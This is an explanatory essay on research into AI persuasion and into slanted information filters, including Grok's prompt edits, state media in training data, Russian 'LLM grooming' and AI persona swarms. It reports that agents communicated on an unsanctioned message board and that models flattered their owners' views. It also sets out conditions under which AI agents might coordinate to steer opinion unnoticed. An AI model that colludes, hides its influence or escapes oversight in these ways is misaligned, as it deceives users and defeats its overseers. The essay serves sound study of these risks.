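In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional campaign advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points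 toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. The effect also reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

Americans had presumably heard far more about Trump than about psychedelics law. In the experiments on search rankings, the effects were also much larger for people who knew nothing about the candidates. A newly announced road charge is probably more like the Massachusetts proposal than a presidential election in this respect.

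*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up, with participants contacted again five to ten months later. The study compared AI models with human persuaders, including championship debaters who had chosen their own issues. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The effect may be different for conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth.

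| Subject of the conversation | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| British policy issues, GPT-4o | about 9 points | 36–42% of it left after one month |
| American presidential candidates | 2 to 3 points | about a third left after one month |
| British policy issues, newer models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
| A conspiracy theory the person believed | belief down by about a fifth | no measurable fading after two months |

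The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 in the long follow-up, and an effect that small could be due to chance. So AI's effects faded, but no faster than people's did.

### Does it help to know the user?

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They gave the model the user's initial rating and reasons, trained it on conversations that included such details along with age, party and other facts, or trained a second model to pick the best reply for that particular person. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, an improvement of about 5%. No single method added more than 1 point. Other changes usually did more:

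| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Using data about the user | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies that a second model predicts will persuade: open models | 2.32 |
| The same: leading commercial models | 0.63 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
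| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Using a second model to pick replies is a form of pooling, because that model learns from many people. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the assistant drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This made a small open model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Learning from many people made open models much more persuasive than learning about one person did, but it added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models.

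A well-funded operator could collect far more data. *Risks from AI persuasion* estimates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, more than 500 times as many as the researchers used.

The main evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 900 people debated subjects such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of increasing the participant's agreement than a human opponent without them (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than that human opponent's, a difference chance could explain. Personal data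 therefore raised GPT-4's odds by about half (1.81 / 1.22 ≈ 1.5). Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

This benefit looks much larger than the one Hackenburg and colleagues found, but it is far less certain. Each kind of opponent took part in only 150 debates, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 only just passed the usual test for significance. The researchers also told GPT-4 to write one or two sentences at each stage, which may have favoured personalisation, because choosing the right argument probably matters more when there is room for only one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), another experimental paper, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

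The best estimate is therefore that tailoring helps a little. It could help more with better data, since an assistant learns much more from two years of emails and conversations than from a few facts and a paragraph of reasons. But tailoring can help only if different arguments work on different people, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ rather little in this way. An assistant that knows the courier well could also choose when to bring up the road charge, or leave it out of the morning summary, but the experiments tested only tailored arguments.

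Someone who wanted to steer the city would gain little from writing a different argument for every resident, because one argument packed with facts would work nearly as well on everyone.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than any psychological technique did. In the *Science* experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less persuasive than plain evidence.

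*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this by limiting the AI to human debaters' speed and message length. The debaters typically took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its whole advantage over debaters who had trained against it.

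Many of the extra claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but telling the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal data would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims made by that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average version.

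The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Waldron reports that Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. People rarely notice the false claims. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

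A model can also mislead people with true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Fact-checking showed that 91% of these theories were false. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued in favour, and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. In a separate experiment, they told the model to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued in favour, and lowered it by 11 when it argued against.

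About 6% of the restricted model's claims in favour of the theories were still false, so the test did not measure the effect of true facts alone. Even so, it suggests that selecting true facts can produce more than a third of the effect of a model that is allowed to make false claims. Most of the theories were false, so the model had few good facts to offer in their favour. By contrast, an assistant arguing for either side of the road charge would have plenty of true facts to choose from.

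### Suggestions that people do not notice

In all these conversations the AI argues openly for a position, but a writing assistant can influence people while appearing only to save them typing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* tested this on 1,506 people who wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers set up the assistant to suggest text that favoured one answer. Its slant appeared in people's posts and in the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

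Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People's attitudes converged towards the AI's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* gives the shift as roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. That is an eighth of the scale, roughly the same as the effect of an openly persuasive conversation, although the scales are not strictly comparable. The shift occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text.

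Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not notice that their views had changed. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Warning people about possible bias made no meaningful difference, but *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning does help in open conversations.

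*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for these shifts. People who write with such an assistant spend less effort searching their memory for ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggests. If the teacher starts a letter to the council and the assistant suggests a sentence about lost business, the teacher may reject it and still spend the next minute thinking about shops instead of asthma.

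### Paid volunteers and missing rivals

Researchers paid nearly everyone in these experiments to take part. Participants in the *Science* experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so they were not bored. But they had signed up for a survey, and the courier has no such reason to spend nine minutes discussing traffic policy with a chatbot. Only 8% of American adults were using a chatbot for election information shortly before the midterms. Waldron reports that Rand also calls getting people to engage with such bots a high bar.

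Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. That could explain a shift measured a minute after the conversation, but probably not one still detectable ten months later.

A bigger problem is that nobody argued for the other side during the experiment, whereas the courier also hears from colleagues, the radio and the teacher. Costello and colleagues show that a second voice can have a large effect. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the experiment with a model stripped of its safeguards, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. A rival campaign would rarely get such a good opportunity, because it would have to know exactly what the first assistant had said.

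AI can also affect what people do, at least when the action takes a few minutes and costs nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to visit a website and enter their name and email address. In the second experiment, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

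However, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. An assistant might therefore help the road charge pass by getting the teacher to vote, without changing the courier's mind or anybody else's. The effect on actions may not last any longer than the effect on opinions. In the experiments with professional fundraisers, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, but when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect.

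### What daily use might add

People who expect larger effects reply that users come back to their assistant every day and usually trust it, unlike a stranger they meet once in a survey. Barnes pointed out in *Risks from AI persuasion* that an AI does not have to persuade anybody permanently if it can bring people back before the effect wears off.

Suppose one conversation moves the courier 9 points towards supporting the charge, 40% of any shift remains a month later, and the courier has a similar conversation every month. If each conversation adds the full 9 points, the total approaches 9 / (1 − 0.4) = 15 points just after a conversation and falls to 6 just before the next. Monthly repetition would then make a passing effect last without making it enormous. The true figure could be higher, because fading seems to slow down. If 40% of the shift remained after each month, almost nothing would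 be left after ten months, yet the long follow-up still found about a seventh of the original effect. The true figure could also be much lower, because the courier would have heard most of the arguments by the third conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists repeated conversations as a question for future research.

The closest thing to a long-term test is *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some discussed personal matters, while others discussed impersonal ones or anything they liked. The trial found that emotional support from AI, even when people had not chosen it, changed their preferences about whether to turn to an AI or a person for help. These preferences were not political, but a change in whom people turn to may matter more in the long run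 than a change of opinion on one policy.

The role of trust in persuasion is less obvious than the reply assumes. In another experiment that Waldron describes, an AI weakened people's conspiracy beliefs even if they thought it was a human expert, so the arguments seem to have worked without special faith in AI. Distrust does weaken persuasion, however. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when trying to correct people's misconceptions about economics if they saw it as politically biased. An assistant that openly campaigned for the road charge might therefore lose influence over the drivers its owner most wanted to win over, while one that only carefully chose which facts to present might keep it.

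Ordinary use also differs from these experiments because most users are asking for information and nobody has told the assistant to persuade them. The assistant probably makes fewer one-sided claims, but users have less reason to be on their guard. Any slant could come from the model's training, its owner or sycophancy, and sycophancy would push different users in different directions.

### How close is this to Barnes's thresholds?

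Barnes's most demanding threshold was for an AI to win the trust of about half the people it talks to, even though they know it may lie. In one study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to various human persuaders. That 48% is close to half, but supporting one policy is far from trusting the AI above everyone else, and these participants did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. When Costello and colleagues measured trust directly, a conversation with a model that promoted a conspiracy theory raised people's trust in AI by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7, which is well short of the threshold.

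The 28-day trial suggests that habits can change within weeks, but it did not measure political influence. Barnes based the companion threshold on the influence of a charismatic partner, and nobody has a good figure for that.

The assistant threshold requires users both to trust the AI's answers and to let it filter most of their information. Many people may already meet the first condition, since three-quarters of those who ask AI factual questions trust the answers. Far fewer meet the second, since only 1% of people name a chatbot as their main source of news. Researchers could test this directly by giving people assistants for six months, slightly slanting half of the assistants, and then asking people whom they believe when their assistant and a friend disagree.

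## Who could steer many filters at once, and has it been done?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers decided which way the assistant leaned. Outside the laboratory, the companies that own filters, governments, outsiders who plant material for filters to find, and conceivably the AI systems themselves could make many filters lean the same way. Owners and governments have already changed filters' output for political reasons, and outsiders keep trying. Very few studies have measured whether anyone's beliefs changed as a result.

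### Owners: Grok and X

An owner can easily steer an assistant by editing its system prompt, the instructions that start each conversation and that users normally don't see.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rewrote the system prompt of Grok, the assistant built into X, several times in the summer of 2025. The New York Times recreated old versions of Grok by giving it the prompts from different dates, then asked each version the same 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives an example. In May, Grok would not say whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence deadlier, and Musk promised to fix it. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect", and this version answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

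By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a Times passage in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So xAI could easily change Grok's answers but had poor control over their direction. After the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok also praised Hitler, and xAI apologised and briefly withdrew it. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant.

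A filter can sometimes be steered without an order from the company's leaders. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes how Grok 4, when a user asked what it thought, inferred that it should agree with its makers and looked up Musk's posts. xAI then told it to rely on its own analysis. Earlier, in May 2025, one employee added a passage about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the passage.

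The evidence about X's ranking is harder to interpret. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000. In a 2024 working paper, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of his posts rose by 138% from mid-July 2024, around the time he endorsed Donald Trump. The endorsement would have attracted attention anyway, so the jump does not prove that anyone changed the ranking. In January 2026 X published code for a new ranking system that replaces most of the hand-written rules with a model based on Grok's design. Such code can rule out a crude instruction to favour one party, but not a preference the model has learned.

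The X feed experiment of 2023 found a conservative shift in some opinions, but could not show whether anyone had intended it. xAI's attempt and the change in Grok's answers are both well documented, but nobody has run a comparable experiment on Grok's users, so the effect on their beliefs is unknown.

### Governments that command filters

China goes furthest in writing political aims into the rules for filters. Its regulations on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to promote "mainstream" values and "positive energy", to register any algorithm that could sway public opinion, and to let users switch personalisation off. Since August 2023, chatbots have also had to uphold "core socialist values". Under a technical standard from 2024, developers test each model on a bank of questions it should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.

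Some of the best evidence on how state filtering affects beliefs comes from the wider Chinese internet. In an experiment with about 1,800 people, published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had almost no effect, because the students hardly used it to read foreign news. When the researchers also encouraged some of them to do so for a few months, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their knowledge and political attitudes changed substantially. So the filtering had been shaping beliefs, and it worked partly because people had stopped looking for what it removed. An assistant that never mentions a subject could likewise lead people to stop looking for it.

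A government can also influence assistants that it doesn't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a paper published in *Nature* in 2026, traced how Chinese state media get into foreign models:

1. They searched a large public collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched state-coordinated media. That was 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.
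2. They gave an open model extra training on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.
3. They asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Human raters, who did not know the purpose of each comparison, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases.

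Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and the difference between languages may partly reflect what ordinary people write in them, but the training experiment makes the causal explanation much more believable. The commercial audits date from 2023 and 2024, though the problem probably persists. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports on the site solomonmg that newer models complete state media phrases from memory at substantially higher rates.

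A government that controls its newspapers for domestic reasons influences foreign assistants as a side effect, without anyone having to plant material. This influence may now give the government another reason to control its newspapers.

TikTok combines the two concerns because its feed reaches people around the world and its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, is subject to Chinese law. Audits have found patterns that need explaining but have not found orders from Beijing. Hazem Ibrahim and colleagues ran 323 experiments with automated accounts before the 2024 American election. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. The gap could exist because Republican videos were more engaging, although the researchers tried to account for this.

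Danit Finkelstein and colleagues (2025) searched for terms such as "Tiananmen" and "Uyghur" on several platforms and found much less criticism of the Chinese government on TikTok than on Instagram or YouTube. In their survey of Americans, heavier TikTok users had a better opinion of China's human rights record, but this may be because people who already thought well of China use TikTok more. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American app and committed to retraining its recommender system. The change reduces the Chinese government's possible influence over what American users see, but gives the new owners the same ability to influence it.

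### Romania: gaming a filter from outside

Russia owns neither TikTok nor Facebook, so it has to influence their rankings from outside. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with nearly 23% of the vote. On 6 December the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

Declassified intelligence documents described by VSquare refer to about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active two weeks before the vote. The organisers coordinated the accounts on Telegram and gave each its own internet address so that they would not look like a network. They also revived 797 accounts that dated from 2016 and had been almost silent. When a feed ranks videos by engagement, activity from a few thousand fake accounts can help a video attract real admirers.

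Later inquiries strengthened the case that an operation took place. According to Green European Journal's *The unfinished story of Romania's annulled election*, prosecutors reported in September 2025 that companies linked to Russia had built up audiences with more than 2,000 Facebook pages, cloned news sites and AI-generated content, then used them to support Georgescu close to polling day. Neither their report nor the court's ruling shows how many votes changed. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said that courts should annul a result only if irregularities demonstrably affected it.

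The official account has also shifted. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said that Russian influence was real but had "nothing to do with the annulment", which rested on hidden campaign funding, unlabelled advertising and the abuse of social media (Fakti.bg's *Romania's presidential election was not annulled because of Russian influence*). Dan mentioned a TikTok report of 27,000 coordinated accounts, but has not yet published his own office's promised report. The European Commission is still investigating whether TikTok did enough to stop people manipulating its recommendations, and may finish in late 2026 or early 2027, according to Digi24's *România a transmis „date confidențiale” la Bruxelles* (2026).

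Georgescu finished about 3.8 percentage points ahead of the third-placed candidate, and the top two went through to the run-off. To put him there, the operation would have had to supply roughly one in six of his votes (3.8 / 23), if those voters would otherwise have stayed at home. Feed experiments on familiar politicians suggest that this would be very hard. But Georgescu was unfamiliar to many voters, and the effects in the search experiments were largest for unfamiliar candidates. On the other hand, the runner-up, Elena Lasconi, also campaigned against the political establishment, so the demand for an outsider was evidently real.

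The annulment also had drawbacks. In a poll soon afterwards, 62% of Romanians called it a bad decision, and by January 2026 Georgescu was the country's most trusted politician, at 36%. An operation can therefore damage trust in elections even if it changes few votes, because people have to decide how to respond without knowing how many votes it changed.

### Planting material for chatbots

The "Pravda" network is a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. It had 370 sites and published about six million articles in 2025, according to Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA*. Because hardly anyone reads the sites, researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the content was meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet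 with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

Planted text can reach an assistant through its training data or through search. In training data, its effect is slow and uncertain. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that material planted on other people's web pages can survive developers' filtering and shift a model's preferences, but that later training removes most of the effect in larger models. Developers can also exclude known sites, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) did with the Pravda network. Search is the quicker route, since an assistant can look up a question and find a Pravda page among the results.

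Tests of chatbots have produced very different figures. The table compares two rounds of tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, with four other tests. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* is a small academic study. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* reports findings by the German broadcaster NDR. The other two tests appear in the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and in *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), a report by Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies from a NATO-accredited research centre.

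| Test | What the testers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 (Pplware) | False claims from the Pravda network | Chatbots repeated them in 33% of cases |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 (Pplware) | Five false claims from the network | Repeated as true in half of cases |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 questions on Kremlin claims, both famous and obscure | 5% of 416 answers supported the claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site |
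| NDR (Centrum.cz) | 30 queries | 2 answers cited the network |
| GDI | Topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream media do not | Two models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | National elections | The network supplied 1% of citations of hostile-state sources |

The studies disagree mostly because they asked different questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In its own test, nearly all references to Pravda sites appeared in answers to very specific questions that reputable media had not covered. It attributes this to "data voids", topics with so little reliable material that a search finds whatever somebody has published. GDI deliberately tested such topics, and even there the chatbots did not always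 endorse the claims they repeated. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

The sources that AI search tools cite also differ by language. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues collected 18,263 answers from four such tools about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, and most of these sources were openly tied to a state, such as Russia's foreign ministry and the state outlet Sputnik. The rate did not rise before the election, though it might have if somebody had been planting material for it. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* reports that the rate for Russian-language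 answers ranged from 16.8% for OpenAI's search tool to 57.5% for Gemini, so the way a company selects sources has a large effect.

None of these studies measured whether readers believed what they read. Planted material seems to have had little influence on answers to ordinary questions in major languages, but it can dominate the answer to an obscure question. The road charge would be a data void in its first week, with only one council document and one newspaper article to find. Someone who put up twenty websites about it could supply most of what the courier's and the teacher's assistants read.

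### Fake people and fake agreement

Unlike a planted article, which reaches an assistant when someone asks the right question, a fake person can join the conversation before anyone asks. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns about groups of AI-controlled personas that keep an identity and a memory, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. Its main concern is false consensus. If personas in a drivers' group, a parents' group and a business forum all turn against the road charge, residents may conclude that everyone agrees.

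Such a swarm can influence filters through their inputs, without controlling any of them. It produces posts and likes that recommender systems count as popularity, and fills the web with text that language models may learn from. A government, a company or a small campaign could run one. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes a variant called "cyborg propaganda", in which real volunteers post AI-written variations on a central message. This variant is harder to detect and may be legal.

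In the *Science* article, 22 researchers give a warning but report no experiment. The article calls the harms "conditional claims", and its historical example is reassuring. In Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people ran that operation by hand, whereas a swarm could run millions of small experiments and copy whatever works. But a swarm's feedback would mostly be likes and replies, and it could not randomly assign posts to users as a platform can, so it would be much quicker to learn what spreads than what persuades. It would also have to drown out dissenters, who greatly weakened conformity in Asch's experiments.

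### Could the systems coordinate by themselves?

For agents that serve different people to steer a population on their own initiative, several things would have to be true at once:

1. The agents have a common aim that depends on what people believe. The courier's and the teacher's assistants have no obvious reason to want the road charge to pass. A shared aim is easier to imagine on a subject that affects all AI systems, such as how tightly to restrict them.
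2. They can act together, either by exchanging messages or because copies of one model reach the same conclusion separately.
3. They combine what they observe, so that they can find out what works.
4. The aim survives from one conversation to the next, and when the company replaces the model.
5. Users, developers and rival systems don't notice, or notice too late.

There is evidence for parts of the second and third conditions. Groups of agents have settled on shared conventions in experiments, and in August 2026 METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Nobody had planned this pooling, so officially separating agents does not guarantee that they stay separate. But those agents were taking part in an evaluation and had no public to persuade. For agents to share information about a test, sharing only has to help each of them with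 its own task. Mass persuasion would require agents with different users and tasks to agree on a political result and work towards it for months. No published evidence shows deployed assistants doing this.

Copies of one model could also push opinion the same way without a common aim, if training gave them all the same slant. Unlike conspirators, they would not change tactics when their influence failed or hide it when somebody looked.

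### How few companies, and what limits them

A common slant matters more if few companies supply the filters. The analytics company Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to the main AI chatbot sites and Gemini a little over 20%. If the leading company supplies 65% of assistant use, and 38% of people get information from AI each week, as in the survey Simon describes, its slant would reach about 25% of the population. If it switched 3 in every 100 of them, as in the earlier road-charge example, the Yes vote would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The same calculation for only the 10% who use chatbots for news gives a rise of 0.2 points. Either rise could decide a very close referendum, but both are far too small to amount to control of the city's opinion.

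These market shares understate concentration because one company can run several filters. Google supplies a search engine, the AI summaries above its results, YouTube and Gemini, while Musk's companies run both X and Grok. If the courier uses Google search to check an answer from Gemini, the same company supplies both.

Competition gives owners some reason to avoid obvious slant, because users who dislike it may leave. It helps much less when rival assistants are trained on the same slanted text, as Waight and colleagues found with state media. Some users may also prefer an assistant that shares their politics, so competition could produce several slanted assistants instead of a neutral one.

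Leaks have quickly exposed crude steering. Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed Grok's move to the right by 8 July, within days of the new instructions. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 AI-written propaganda sites and found that 50 had mistakenly published fragments of the instructions to the model, including a note to talk positively about Putin. But a slant that a company trains into a model leaves no such instructions to find, and steering that nobody noticed would not be among the public cases.

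Audits don't depend on luck, and an auditor needs far less data to detect a slant than an owner needs to measure its effect. The owner needs honest answers from about 80,000 people to find out whether a slant has moved public opinion by one point. An auditor needs only about 1,600 answers from each version of an assistant (16 × 0.25 / 0.05²) to find out whether it mentions the charge's health benefits in 45% of its answers instead of 50%, and software can collect those in an afternoon. But the auditor has to guess which subject and which kind of user the slant targets. The Times asked Grok the same 41 questions each time. A test like that would miss a slant that appeared only in answers to undecided voters who had used the assistant for a year.

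## Can people be protected, and could protective filters make things worse?

An outside audit can miss a slant that an assistant shows only to certain users, but software working for one of those users could check every answer that user gets. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes proposed this kind of protection, using AI systems that recognise manipulation and filter what people read. This would help people who trusted the right filter but could leave those who trusted the wrong one worse off than before.

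### A filter that works for its user

In Barnes's optimistic scenario, independent groups set standards of truthfulness for AI. Most people then install browser extensions that hide anything that doesn't come from a certified human or a certified truthful AI. On disputed questions, the certified systems mostly report what different groups believe instead of choosing a side. Barnes thought timing would matter a great deal, because people who adopt these filters before persuasion becomes powerful would have some protection. After a "point of no return", whoever controls the persuasive systems could also take over the certification process.

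Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, focus more on whom the software works for. A platform agent serves the company that controls it, while an agent advocate acts only for its user, as a lawyer should. The courier's advocate might read several social networks, combine the useful posts into one feed and leave out the advertisements, without letting the networks track the courier. They expect platform agents to win by default, because the big platforms already have users, data and billions in AI investment to recoup. People can still piece together their news from several platforms, but an agent that browses for them would choose both the information and how to present it.

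An advocate would cut the connection between a company's interests and what its users see. But the advocate would still influence users' beliefs, and they would depend on a single filter more than before. If a million advocates ran on the same model, they could all make the same mistake about the road charge.

### Retreating behind trusted AIs

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, worries that people will respond to AI persuasion by blocking everyone except the AIs and people they trust. Whoever controls a trusted AI would then gain the influence that its users hoped to escape, and outsiders could no longer warn those users.

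One reply is that a good filter would need to block very little. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead the courier into a mistake, an equally capable AI working for the courier can predict it too and explain the mistake. Strangers who want the courier's attention might also have to pay a deposit, which they would lose if their message proved harmful. This should work fairly well against threats and false claims about traffic.

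Dai's harder case is a conversation about what is right or fair, where there is no agreed way to check the answer. An attacker could generate a hundred reasonable arguments and send the most persuasive one. The courier's filter would receive only that argument, and might detect a pattern only after several messages that all push the same way.

Even a fairly accurate filter can remove a lot of honest opinion. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 messages about the road charge are manipulative, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly blocks 10% of the rest. It blocks 45 manipulative messages and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of what it removes is honest. If the honest messages it blocks mostly express unfamiliar views, the user ends up in an epistemic bubble. If the filter keeps labeling outside sources as manipulative, the user may also come to distrust them, which would produce an echo chamber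 in Nguyen's sense.

Filters could also affect what people dare to say. Suppose the courier comes to support the charge and wants to tell other drivers why. The courier's assistant warns that the other drivers' filters will flag such a sudden change as a sign of manipulation. If the courier keeps quiet, the other drivers miss an honest argument because it doesn't match what their filters predict a driver would think. Dai fears that such predictions could come to determine which moral ideas spread.

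Schroeder and colleagues propose milder, optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm of fake personas and let users hide them or rank them lower. The shields could pool anonymous reports to warn everyone early. But a swarm could send false reports that clear its own propaganda and flag genuine opponents. Labels seem safer than blocking, because a user can still read a labelled post and discover that the label was wrong.

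### How could anyone check an assistant's loyalty?

Users probably can't protect themselves just by paying attention. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent readers chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote as "sponsored". In the last column of the table, a score of 100% would mean that everyone noticed the promotion and named only sponsored books. People who noticed nothing scored zero.

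| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

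The warning and labels made only a small difference to people's choices, which could be due to chance. Acting secretly made the chatbot about 20 points less persuasive, but people using it still chose sponsored books at nearly twice the rate of people using search. They had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another, so we can't infer much from these figures about how easily an assistant could change a firm opinion on a road charge. The low detection rates are more worrying, because people would probably find a political slant just as hard to notice.

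A user who suspects a slant may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that adding an instruction of roughly two dozen words removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested. Harmful sponsored products remained a problem, and people have to know they need the defence in order to use it.

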